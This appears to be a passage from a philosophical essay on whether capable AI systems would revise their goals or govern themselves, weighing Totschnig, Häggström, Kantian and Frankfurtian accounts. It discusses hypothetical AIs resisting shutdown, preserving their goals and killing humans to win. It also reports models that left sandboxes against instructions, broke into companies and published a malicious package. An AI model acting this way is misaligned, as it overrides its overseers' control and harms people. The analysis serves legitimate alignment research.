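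The same scoring can sometimes favour a change of goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip agent, reads its source code and gives it an ultimatum. If the agent adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the kidnapper will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. If the agent refuses, the kidnapper will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. Switching would lead to more paperclips, so the agent rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that the ultimatum seems not to work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial theory of rational choice designed partly to make agents immune to such blackmail.

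Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explain why it can fail for an agent to behave like a conservationist while keeping its old goal. If others can at least partly see the agent's goal, and the agent cares how they will treat it, it may have to actually change the goal to be treated better. Bostrom gives a peaceful example, in which an agent makes honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals. Agents might also delete part of a goal if that part is too unlikely to matter to justify the storage it takes up.

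These exceptions show that step 4 is too strong, since a rational agent will sometimes change its final goal. But they don't undermine the first two steps, because in each case the agent changes its goal only when the change serves the old one. Totschnig's objection is more fundamental, because he rejects the table's assumption that an agent's goal is separate from its understanding of the world.

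### What counts as a paperclip?

Suppose a superintelligent paperclip maker has used up all the paper in the world, and all the people, as raw material. Totschnig asks, following the philosopher Steve Petersen, whether a bent piece of wire is still a paperclip when there is no paper to clip and nobody to clip it. If it isn't, turning the universe into bent wire would not achieve the goal, and an agent that understood this would stop well short of doing so. The answer depends partly on what gives words their meaning, which philosophers still dispute. Totschnig concludes that nobody can predict what a superhuman agent would decide.

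A designer might try to avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes, without mentioning what the objects are for. Petersen thinks this might keep the meaning fixed. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on other terms, and ultimately on scientific theories that could turn out to be wrong. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. An agent might be ordered to conserve phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Like someone interpreting an old constitution, the agent would have to choose between the order's original meaning, which nothing could fulfil, and what the people who gave it would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry.

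Bostrom accepts that an AI might have "ontological crises", in which it discovers that its earlier ways of thinking about values were confused. Defenders of the finality argument can still say that the goal keeps the same name, and hope that a well-chosen name gives designers some control. Totschnig thinks this hope is misplaced. He argues that an agent that reinterprets its goal in ways its makers can't foresee has, for all practical purposes, "full autonomy", his term for deciding one's own goal.

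His argument is persuasive about control but less so about autonomy. Suppose a customs officer with orders to tax fish oil learns that whales are mammals and, to his superiors' surprise, stops taxing whale oil. He is still carrying out their order, with better knowledge of zoology, and their failure to predict the new policy doesn't make it a law he gave himself. In terms of the paperclip table, he is using the same column and has only changed his mind about what belongs in it.

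The phlogiston case comes closer to self-legislation, because the facts of chemistry don't determine which reading the agent should adopt. The agent needs a principle of interpretation to choose one, but it may well have learned that principle in training, along with the goal.

### Whether a goal is worth pursuing

Totschnig's other objection, which he considers incontrovertible, concerns whether a goal is valid. He argues that a general intelligence would understand itself and its history as well as the outside world, so it would also understand what goals are. In his view, a goal has force only because it serves some value or principle, and a goal that serves none is "irrelevant and moot". A general AI would know this, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised, and might well abandon the one its makers gave it.

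Philosophers have located the source of values in the objective world, in reason itself (as Kant did), in evolution and in each subject's own will. Whichever view is right, Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values in that source.

Totschnig thinks his opponents have missed this because they imagine future AI as being like present machines. In 2020 he could point out that a self-driving car's understanding was limited to road traffic, so its understanding of its goal could not shift. Segerdahl (2022), in a comment on the article, worries that this correction projects an image of ourselves onto future AI in place of the image of present machines, and questions whether that is a sensible aim. The contrast with present machines is also out of date, because current models can explain all four views about values and apply them to their own instructions. If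 general understanding produces goal revision, trained models should show signs of it, and the evidence about their values is a better test than the self-driving car.

The argument's weak point is the step from knowing that goals need reasons to being moved by those reasons. The paperclip agent might conclude that nothing of value depends on making more paperclips than people can use, and might still keep making them. An atheist who studies canon law can tell which marriages the Catholic Church considers valid without feeling bound by its rulings. Someone who learns that people crave sugar because calories were scarce for their ancestors will probably still want cake.

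Totschnig could reply that a craving isn't a goal, since someone who has a goal takes it to be worth pursuing. That is true of many human goals, but in the finality argument, "goal" means whatever an agent in fact works towards, and an agent can work towards paperclips without considering them worthwhile. Such an agent would treat the discovery that its goal has no ground as one more fact about the world, not as a reason to give up the goal.

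Totschnig's inference holds for a system that pursues a goal only while it judges the goal to be justified, but he doesn't show that every general intelligence must work this way. The inference is weakest on the view that values come from the subject's own will, because an agent whose will is set on making paperclips would find that same goal when it looked to its will for values.

Häggström had a similar exchange with the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its real goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some more fundamental measure. By this reasoning, any goal that an agent gives up on reflection was never final, which protects the finality argument from counterexamples but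 leaves it with almost no content. Häggström concedes that there is "a bit of circularity" here, because he assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

### One word for two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reach a conclusion similar to Totschnig's by examining a standard argument for catastrophic risk. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but that the readings differ. People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because they imagine an agent with *general* intelligence, which can think about everything humans can, only better. The orthogonality thesis, however, is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find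 good means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" means different things in the two premises.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Those who warn of catastrophe suppose that such a system could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they apparently suppose that it couldn't conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because a system that can consider means outside the game should also be able to consider goals outside it.

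Müller and Cannon's human examples don't quite support this. An adult lets a young child win at chess because they care more about the child's enjoyment than the game, and a general gives up a battle to win the war. Both give up a lesser goal for a greater one they already have, which the finality argument allows. Müller and Cannon need cases in which people revise their deepest goals, and they do point out that humans sometimes reflect on their goals on ethical grounds, revise them and act accordingly.

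Häggström answers that nothing stops the Go system from having the thoughts that were said to be inaccessible to it. In his view, a superintelligent agent could and sometimes would reflect on its final goal, but it would rarely change that goal, because it would have to judge the alternatives by the goal it already had. He also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. For example, a more intelligent agent can still consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely to conclude that the claim is true.

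Häggström then argues that the Go system would consider it false that killing all humans has negative utility, because to the system "negative utility" means winning fewer games. But a system that understood English would know that people who call killing bad aren't talking about its record at Go. His argument is stronger when he defines "bad" independently of the system's goal, for example as increasing the world's suffering relative to its pleasure. The system could then agree that killing everyone is bad and still do it, because its only goal is to win at Go.

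The ability to plan across every domain, including politics, energy and persuasion, is enough to make an agent hard to control, even if all of that planning serves one narrow end. This answers the charge of equivocation. Müller and Cannon are right that such an agent would be able to question its goal, but they haven't shown that it would act on its conclusion.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

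Häggström admits that his defence fails if three contested claims about morality are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He also warns that humans might not survive even if all three claims are true. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might convert all matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

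Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, focuses on the link between moral knowledge and action. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that he cites, about 65% of specialists in the nature of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. They were more divided over internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. About 41% were for it and 45% against.

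Dung argues that even the strongest internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence moral. Internalists usually accept that there could be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice, but never feels any inclination to do what she says people ought to do. They only deny that her statements express genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Its lack of sincere moral judgements wouldn't prevent it from killing everyone.

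The same reasoning applies to Totschnig's claim about validity. He could stipulate that truly recognising a goal as invalid requires ceasing to pursue it. But then an agent could answer every question about validity correctly without "truly recognising" that any goal is invalid, and making it better at answering wouldn't change that.

Dung's explanation of why people revise their goals is less convincing. He suggests that the final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This is hard to reconcile with hunger strikers, some of whom starve to death for a principle. His alternative suggestion, that human goals may depend on reasoning in a way that the goals of AI systems don't, is easier to defend.

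It also fits how developers train many systems. In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the reward, and Dung points out that developers can make systems excellent at collecting almost any reward, including a meaningless one. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points. However, a system may not adopt its reward as its goal, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train very broad abilities with an arbitrary reward.

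The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suspects that some goals and abilities are linked. He hypothesizes that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation depend on each other, so removing the second ability might damage the first. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis because it still allows for an intelligent system without moral concern, but it would mean that highly capable systems tend to acquire moral concern by default. The hypothesis is a more promising basis for the causal reading than Totschnig's argument because it makes a claim about how systems learn, which researchers can test. However, it explains only how a system might acquire a good goal in the first place, not how it would come to abandon a bad one.

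### Agents that reason imperfectly

The finality argument describes an agent that foresees the results of its choices and always picks the option that scores highest, but real systems fall short of this. Dennis (2020), a computer scientist replying to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, argues that Totschnig's conclusion may be right for a different reason. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so every agent works with an imperfect one. An agent that avoided every action it believed would change its goal could therefore still change it by mistake. For example, the paperclip agent could install an update to speed up its planning and end up valuing staples instead, perhaps without noticing.

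Limited time and memory also make it sensible for an agent to accept a good enough option instead of searching for the best. Some agents prefer a safe, modest result to a risky one with a higher average. Dennis argues that the case for fixed goals starts to fail for both kinds of agent. Some of them might change their goals deliberately.

It is unclear whether greater capability makes accidental changes of goal more likely. A more capable agent is better at predicting the effects of an update, which should reduce accidents, but it can also rewrite more of itself, which creates more opportunities for them. An accidental change of goal isn't self-legislation, just as a man whose tastes change after a head injury didn't give himself his new goals.

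Dennis also questions whether autonomy requires the ability to change one's final goal. She imagines a system whose top-level aim is to serve humanity. It makes paperclips for a while, judges that the world has enough, and moves on to something else. Most people would probably call it autonomous, although its highest aim never changes. She adds that if designers could give an AI its values, it might be fully autonomous and still reliably friendly. Totschnig could object that such a system only chooses means, but he also holds that a superintelligence may be unable to change some of the values it discovers, so he can't claim that a fixed highest value always rules out autonomy.

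### Intelligence as its own goal

The philosopher Nick Land draws the opposite conclusion from Omohundro's work. Omohundro had identified *drives*, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, that help with almost any final goal. In *Against Orthogonality*, quoted at length in the blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land argues that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He gives an evolutionary reason: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." On this account, people value courage or friendship for its own sake only because it once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Land expects a self-improving intelligence to eventually pursue only its own growth, because he thinks an intelligence held to an outside purpose will lose to one that isn't.

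Even if Land is right about where values come from, people may still have other values. Parental love may exist because it helped to spread genes, but parents love their children, not their genes, and many use contraception. Land's word "hypertrophy" implies this too, since a value that has outgrown its original use is no longer merely a means. *Of Machines and Monkeys* similarly argues that if nature contains no higher purposes, people are free to choose their own goals and need not choose the growth of intelligence.

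An AI built to make paperclips has the same reason as any other to improve itself, so it needn't fall behind its competitors while it is preparing. It falls behind when it starts spending resources on paperclips while a rival spends its own on further growth. Miller and colleagues describe a similar process among many equally matched AIs. Each gains a slight advantage by replacing a little of its original goal with one that makes other AIs treat it better, and the survivors end up with almost the same goals. In their scenario, the original AI still cares a little about paperclips. An AI far more powerful than everything around it would face no such pressure. Land's prediction is therefore plausible if many AIs compete, and in that case competition would cause much of the change that he attributes to intelligence.

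Land also adapts a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, and it might also change his values in ways he can't work out without taking it. Land thinks that refusing means placing something above thought, and that nobody can give reasons for doing so without relying on thought.

But the paperclip agent can assess such an offer by the goal it already has, without knowing what its new values would be. Suppose it would make 1,000,000 paperclips if it declined an upgrade. If it accepted, it would make 2,000,000 if its goal survived the upgrade but only 10,000 if the goal changed. With a 30% chance that the goal changes, the expected number from accepting is 0.7 × 2,000,000 + 0.3 × 10,000 = 1,403,000, so the agent accepts. With a 60% chance, the expected number is 806,000, so it declines.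 The two options are equal when the chance is about 50%.

An agent that cares only about paperclips might therefore knowingly risk losing that goal to become more capable. If it accepted many such upgrades, the risk that one of them would replace its goal would be high. Pursuing capability can thus lead an agent to revise its goal even if Totschnig's claim about validity and Land's claim about the purpose of intelligence are false.

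### When a changed goal would be the system's own

If Totschnig is right, enough general capability would tend to produce goal revision, which would considerably strengthen the causal reading. The finality argument supports the opposite conclusion, because a more capable agent would be better at foreseeing and preventing changes to its goal. Its goal would therefore become more secure as it improved, except where bargaining, threats or a worthwhile gamble gave it a reason to change. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, accommodates both possibilities by treating an agent's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the agent reflects, and asking where it could come to rest. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis holds, but in only one place if the Tall Order holds. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, or none.

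None of these arguments settles which picture is correct for the systems people will build, but they show that the answer depends on whether a system's motives respond to its judgements about what is worth doing. Capability alone doesn't determine this, because training could produce a system whose motives do respond, or one that discusses value brilliantly and is unmoved by it.

Even if greater capability reliably led AI systems to revise their goals, that would not be enough to make them self-legislating. The agent in Häggström's story gives up its paperclip goal because a kidnapper has threatened it, and the kidnapper chooses the new goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* describes a very poor system that accepts payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. An agent that takes a risky upgrade accepts the chance of a new goal but doesn't choose which one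 it gets. None of these agents adopts a principle because it accepts that principle as binding, as self-legislation requires.

Someone can also legislate for herself without revising anything. The trainee who refuses to deceive customers might have learned the rule from her parents, examined it at twenty and kept it. Totschnig gives the example of a person who leaves a political cause to devote herself to her family. Here too, the reason for the change matters more than the change itself. She may have been giving herself a law if she left because she had come to think she owed her family more, but not if she left because her party threatened her.

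Totschnig's general AI would at least change its goal for a reason of this second kind. But "full autonomy" in his sense only requires that an agent determine its own goal, while self-legislation also requires that the agent be bound by the goal it has chosen. An AI that replaced its goal whenever it found a better argument might therefore not be self-legislating. Kant's stricter conditions also raise the question of whether values that an agent finds in the outside world could count as self-given, even if those values are true.

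## What does giving oneself a law require?

An agent that gives itself a law must adopt a principle that binds it, which takes more than choosing a goal. Kantians look for the source of that binding force in the form of the agent's reasons. Other philosophers look to what the agent thinks of its own motives, or to a living thing's need to keep itself alive. In the handbook chapter *Autonomy*, Wheeler connects the question to the familiar fear of a superintelligence whose self-generated goals diverge from human ones, and asks what conditions a machine would have to meet to govern itself. The billing agent comes closer to self-legislation on some of these accounts than on others, and the accounts also differ on whether more capability would help.

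### Reasons that hold for everyone

For Kant, roughly, an agent gives itself a law when it acts only on principles that it could will everyone to act on. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) argue from this idea that a truly autonomous machine could not behave unethically, and that a machine that ignores human interests is merely independent of human control.

1. Behaviour is autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
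2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Therefore no autonomous action is unethical.

The first step is to distinguish actions from mere behaviour. A hiccup has physical causes, but nobody hiccups for a reason. Holding one's breath to stop hiccups has physical causes too, but it can also be explained by the person's reasons: they find hiccups annoying and have heard that this helps. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation. Circuits cause everything a machine does, but that wouldn't prevent it from acting, because an action can have both kinds of explanation.

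The third step relies on the idea that reasons are universal. If certain facts justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone in the same position. Hooker and Kim derive from this a *generalization principle*: an agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons are consistent with the assumption that everyone who has those reasons acts the same way.

Suppose someone lies only because it is convenient. By the universality of reasons, she is choosing a policy on which everyone lies whenever it is convenient. But if everyone did that, nobody would believe such lies, including hers. So she is adopting a policy that she cannot adopt, because it would defeat her purpose. Hooker and Kim conclude that her reasons contradict themselves and therefore can't explain what she did.

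The principle allows some lies. In one example, workers in an Amsterdam office building tell the Nazi police that they don't know where Anne Frank's family is, although the family is hiding in the building. The workers lie to avoid tipping off the police, and they would still achieve this if everyone with the same reason lied, even if the police believed none of them.

A second principle forbids an agent to choose a plan that it must rationally expect to interfere with another agent's plan. If I interfere with you for certain reasons, you could have the same reasons to interfere with me. I would then endorse interference with my own plans, which amounts to deciding not to do what I decide to do. Hooker and Kim use this principle to argue that autonomous machines would not take over.

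### Does a liar fail to act?

The trouble starts with the second step. People often explain lies by convenience. A car salesman falsely says that a car has had one owner because the truth would lose him the sale. Anyone who knows his reason understands why he lied and could have predicted it, even though the reason doesn't justify the lie. His plan works because most people tell the truth, and he knows that they do.

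Hooker and Kim make the step harder to defend by saying that reasons need not be good or convincing. They describe a driver who avoids a safe bridge because she once had an accident there and crossing it makes her nervous. Her aversion may be irrational, but they accept that she acts. The salesman's reason fits his purpose at least as well as hers does. They could answer that her reason is coherent and his isn't, because he can't will his policy for everyone. But he may never have tried to. If he believed that convenience justified his lie, he would have to say that it justified everyone else's lies too, but if he admits that he has no justification, he doesn't contradict himself.

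If unethical behaviour isn't action, a theft is more like an involuntary movement, and it is hard to see why anyone should blame the thief. In his chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Kant scholar Dieter Schönecker reads Kant as holding that a scoundrel is still autonomous, because even a scoundrel wants to some extent to be good. Autonomy is then a capacity that people can fail to use. This explains why people can be blamed, but it removes the guarantee that Hooker and Kim offer, since a truly autonomous machine could still behave unethically.

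Even a machine that passed both of their tests might be dangerous. The generalization principle catches plans that work only while other people refrain from doing the same. The paperclip maker's plan passes, because if everyone turned matter into paperclips there would be more paperclips. The second principle should catch it, since people's plans generally require them to stay alive, but the argument for that principle assumes that the agent would object to similar treatment. A consistent paperclip maker would let someone melt it down whenever this produced more paperclips. Like a fanatic who accepts for himself what he does to others, it may be monstrous without being incoherent.

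The concept of autonomy doesn't make machines safe. A machine that reliably acted on reasons it could will for everyone, and respected other agents' plans, would be much better to have around than one that was only independent, but somebody would still have to build it.

### What the machine would need

Hooker and Kim propose that such a machine would follow if-then rules in which the "if" part gives the real reason for the action, in full generality. They imagine an ambulance whose designer wants to use the siren to get non-emergency patients to their appointments faster. The designer writes a separate rule for each route and each hour of the day. Each rule passes the test of universal adoption because it is so specific that nothing would change if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason behind all the rules is speed, and if every ambulance used its siren for speed, other drivers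 would ignore sirens.

The machine would have to find its own general reason for acting, imagine everyone acting on it, and use its knowledge of the world to judge what would happen. In 2019 this looked extremely difficult, and Hooker and Kim thought machines might manage it only in limited domains such as driving or household chores. A current language model can do it in conversation for almost any plan, and a more capable one would do it better.

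Capability doesn't ensure that the result of the test controls what the machine does. Hooker and Kim insist that a neural network's output is a cause of a robot's behaviour and not a reason for it, so the robot must also produce reasons that someone can check. Suppose the billing agent writes that it left the customer records alone because changing them would wrong the customers. That might be why it left them alone, or it might be a plausible explanation added to something the agent would have done anyway. Anthropic's model denied that publishing a malicious package to a registry counted as attacking the registry. As with the narrow siren rule, the model was clever enough to pass a test of its reasons by describing them too narrowly.

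### Kantians who say no machine qualifies

Schönecker argues that coherent reasoning isn't enough because the moral law has to be felt. On his reading of Kant, people learn what they ought to do through reason, but they learn that they really ought to do it through a feeling of respect. In his view, a computer has no inner life and therefore no feelings, so it can't understand what it is for a law to be binding or act from duty, though it can act in accordance with duty.

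He supports this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, which her science never taught her. In the same way, a computer could have all the facts about the moral law and still lack what people learn by feeling respect for it.

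This would explain how a system could write excellent commentary on Kant without recognising any obligation. But Schönecker himself points out that a holy will, such as God's, always wants what is good, so it never experiences the moral law as a command and needs no feeling of respect. He admits that it isn't easy to say how such a will acts for the sake of the law. If it can, though, respect may be something humans need because they are tempted, rather than part of autonomy itself.

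The other problem is whether computers could have feelings. Schönecker concedes that if minds evolved out of matter, one could in principle arise in a computer. He considers this very unlikely, because a single living cell is already far more complex than a computer, and he sees no more reason to think a computer has a mind than to think a sewing machine does. A sewing machine is a poor comparison for systems that can discuss their own reasoning. But that skill is weak evidence of feeling, since a model that learned from human writing would describe feelings whether or not it had any. Greater capability could meet Schönecker's condition only if feeling came with it, and nobody knows whether it does. He adds that even a computer with feelings would lack respect for the law, because that feeling comes from a reason that isn't part of nature, a premise that no discovery about machines could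 support or refute.

Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, exclude machines for a different reason. They argue that, for Kant, a moral agent chooses the law over her inclinations. A machine has no inclinations to overcome, so it never makes that choice and has no will. They are responding to the philosopher Thomas Powers, who thinks a machine could be an ideal Kantian agent because it would have no weakness of will. They side with Ryan Tonkens, who holds that people count as moral agents only because they can break the moral law.

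The holy will is also a problem for the claim that autonomy requires temptation, because Kant treats it as perfectly good even though it has nothing to overcome. Temptation is necessary for duty to feel like duty, but it doesn't follow that autonomy requires it. Machines also probably have something like inclinations. Training gave the models that broke out of their tests in 2026 a strong push towards finishing the task, which competed with their instructions as an inclination would, even if the models felt nothing. Powers's ideal agent has a different weakness. It would never stray from the law, but the law would be its programmers' because they choose its moral categories.

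### Endorsing one's own motives

A smoker can want a cigarette and wish she didn't want it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an account of self-government on this ability to have desires about one's desires. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) summarises the account as requiring an agent to form such second-order desires and act on them. On this account, a stamp collector who is glad to love stamps governs herself when she collects them, but the smoker doesn't govern herself when she lights up against her own wishes.

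Frankfurt's account doesn't require a universal law, so it restricts the content of an agent's principles less than Kant's does. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would count as autonomous if it reflected on that goal and was content to have it. The account therefore gives no reason to expect that autonomy would make machines good.

The billing agent has a strong tendency to finish its work. Applying the account means asking whether the agent has any attitude towards that tendency, and whether the attitude affects what it does. If asked whether it would rather be less persistent, the agent will give a thoughtful answer. But suppose it says that it would sooner give up than touch forbidden records, and then touches them. The smoker also acts against her stated wish, but she does something about it, such as throwing the packet away or asking a friend to stop her. A system whose stated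 wishes never led it to resist or alter its own tendencies would have a much weaker claim to having those wishes.

Developers have built a kind of self-criticism into training. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes a method called *Constitutional AI*, in which a model criticises its own answers using a written list of principles and revises them, and the developers then train it on the revisions. The model's criticism changes how it later behaves, but people write the principles and decide when to run the process. Greater capability would help the model apply the principles more accurately without making them any more its own.

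The case also shows a general problem with Frankfurt's account. If the same training produced both the tendency and the approval of it, the approval does little to make the tendency the system's own. Third- or fourth-order desires wouldn't help, because training could have produced those too. Critics have raised the same problem about people, since someone brought up under oppression may sincerely endorse her own subordination. They therefore add conditions on how an agent acquired its values.

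Formosa and colleagues adopt these conditions. They require *authenticity*, which means that an agent's values are its own and not the result of manipulation or oppression, and *competency*, which covers critical reflection and attitudes such as self-respect and self-trust. They also say an autonomous agent must have a reasonable range of worthwhile options. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who isn't directing his life because he can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later.

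Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems lack even genuine agency, let alone autonomy, because they pursue objectives that others programmed, learn little from their surroundings and can't revise their basic values. A chatbot can print "I respect myself" without the self-understanding that self-respect requires. Formosa and colleagues compare such systems to people shaped by severe oppression, since training imposes values that the systems can't critically examine and change.

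Part of this case is out of date. The billing agent adjusts its plan all night as tests fail, and nobody programmed the 2026 models to break into real companies, so "pre-programmed objectives" is a poor description of what governs them. But this doesn't show that they choose their own values, and autonomy is harder to achieve than agency. Greater skill would improve an agent's reflection, but it wouldn't supply self-respect, which many brilliant people lack. Nor would it supply options, which depend on permission, so a superb agent confined to a sandbox would lack them just as the man in the pit does.

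Training is only partly comparable to oppression. Oppression harms someone who already has interests and might have lived otherwise, but an untrained network has no wishes for training to suppress. The comparison fits the later stages of training better, when developers change a model that already has tendencies of its own.

Formosa and colleagues allow that a future system without consciousness might have limited moral agency if it combined built-in ethical principles with learning and handled a wide range of new cases. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, also thinks that AI is unlikely to meet the standard for moral agency, and proposes treating legal agency separately. A corporation, for example, can own property, make contracts and be sued without anyone deciding whether it legislates for itself.

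### Norms that come from staying alive

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets three conditions for autonomous agency that a language model fails. They belong to a tradition that explains minds through living bodies. *Individuality* means the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings. *Normativity* means its own need to keep going makes some things good for it and others bad. *Interactional asymmetry* means the system is the source of what it does, rather than merely undergoing it.

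A bacterium's metabolism makes the membrane and chemical network that the bacterium consists of. The bacterium would fall apart without constant upkeep, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone thinks. It also swims toward higher concentrations of sugar by itself. By contrast, when a nurse serves a patient's needs, the patient isn't the one acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros find that ChatGPT fails the first condition because people and equipment keep it in existence. It is even hard to say whether the agent would be the text passing through the network, the network itself, or the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it is processing. ChatGPT fails the second condition because other people chose the measure of error used to train it, and answering badly does not threaten its existence. It partly meets the third. A bare model only reacts to a prompt, but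 a model that writes itself plans and notes has some control over its later behaviour.

Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that a language model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to, but coding agents now run tests, find their errors and correct them without being asked. This makes them look more like the source of what they do. Their norms are no more their own than before, because a company chose the tests and the agents lose nothing when they fail.

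On this account, capability clearly doesn't determine whether something has norms of its own. The bacterium can do almost nothing and qualifies, while an agent that could do every job in the world might not. But the bacterium doesn't legislate for itself. It never chose to need sugar and can't consider whether to follow the gradient. Kant would call a person who acted purely on such a need heteronomous. The account explains how a thing can have norms that nobody gave it, but self-legislation also requires choosing a principle and accepting it as binding.

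Defenders might reply that self-maintenance is still necessary, since nothing can matter to an agent with nothing to lose. People who die for a principle look like counterexamples. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer this objection because they don't confine self-maintenance to metabolism. In their account, a person is also a network of habits and commitments that sustain one another. They write that they are driven to get their argument right partly because they identify as philosophers. A martyr could be preserving that sort of identity when she gives up her life.

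The answer is a good one, but it makes it easier for machines to qualify. Suppose an agent keeps notes that shape its conduct, and its conduct shapes the notes. Over months it might come to sustain a pattern of habits without a metabolism. Present agents do this only in a small way, and their owners can delete the notes. Still, once habits can substitute for a living body, an agent no longer has to be alive, and a machine could meet the condition without being able to keep its own hardware running.

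### Someone else chose the machine's aims

Perhaps the most common reason for denying that machines are self-legislating is that people gave them their principles. Fedotova (2023) argues in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent* that an AI's aims always come from humans, so its "will" is really theirs. She cites a passage in which Kant says that if God were the cause of people's actions, they would resemble Jacques de Vaucanson's automata, which were eighteenth-century mechanical figures. Even if such a figure could think and the immediate causes of its movements lay inside it, the ultimate cause would be someone else.

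But human principles have outside causes too. Evolution gave people their drives, and parents and neighbours gave most of them their first ideas of right and wrong. If an outside origin rules out self-legislation, nobody has ever legislated for themselves. Kant avoids this conclusion by holding that a human being also exists outside the natural order of causes, and that God creates the person without causing the person's deeds. Nothing observable distinguishes such a being from one that belongs wholly to nature, so someone who accepts Kant's solution for people but denies it to machines has no evidence for the distinction.

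Gransche's *Normgiving Technology?* gives a more usable answer for people. They can take a principle from tradition and make it their own by acknowledging it as binding when they could have rejected it. The trainee who learned from her parents not to deceive people can therefore be as autonomous as a philosopher who worked out the rule alone. Yet Gransche also holds that machines are heteronomous because designers construct them. He can't rely on origin alone to settle the question for machines after rejecting it as the test for people.

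Gransche also argues that a person can accept that a rule is valid for everyone and still decide not to follow it today, which he thinks no robot could do. A fully autonomous car might say that it didn't want to go to Munich. This contrast has weakened, since Mythos 5 sometimes left its sandbox even after researchers had told it to stop and report instead. The ability to break a rule is also an odd mark of self-legislation, because for Hooker and Kim, someone who makes an exception for himself is no longer acting on a law at all. This ability shows that the rule doesn't control an agent mechanically, but an agent that broke rules whenever it liked would have no law.

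When a machine departs from what its designers intended, Fedotova would call that an error, which people will correct. That makes her position impossible to test. On her view, intended behaviour carries out the designers' will and any other behaviour is a fault, so no behaviour could count as evidence that a machine gives itself a law.

Parents want their children to be honest, and honesty can still become the child's own principle. Designers also want a system to have certain aims, whereas evolution has no intentions. That might be a remaining difference between AI systems and people, but it matters less than the developer's continuing control. A mother can't change her grown daughter's conscience overnight, while a developer can retrain a model whose conclusions it dislikes. A principle that lasts only as long as someone else tolerates it is a poor candidate for a law. Children also meet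 friends, teachers and books that their parents didn't choose, and can use one influence to criticise another. A model learns from far more writers than any child does, but one company selects the material and decides which of the resulting tendencies to keep.

If a developer rewards a model for approving of its values, the model's approval is weak evidence that it has found reasons for them, because it would probably say it approves either way. A six-year-old who says grace at dinner is in a similar position. If she still says it at thirty, after many chances to stop, that is better evidence that she has her own reasons. Experiments on models' values therefore need to measure more than what models say about themselves.

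A principle isn't heteronomous just because it came from outside the agent. It matters more whether the agent would give the principle up if it found the reasons for it bad, and keep to it under pressure if it found them good. Greater capability would help an agent find and weigh those reasons. Whether it acted on its conclusion would depend on its training and on whether its developers overrode that conclusion.

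### Could general intelligence include self-legislation?

Negarestani and Wolfendale hold that a truly general intelligence must be self-legislating. Urbanomic's *Artificial Will* places them, along with Ray Brassier, in a "neo-rationalist" school and contrasts it with Bostrom and his orthogonality thesis. Their claim is stronger than Totschnig's prediction that a general AI may well revise its goal. If self-legislation is part of what general intelligence is, the argument against the popular inference fails when read as a conceptual argument, the reading on which it looked strongest.

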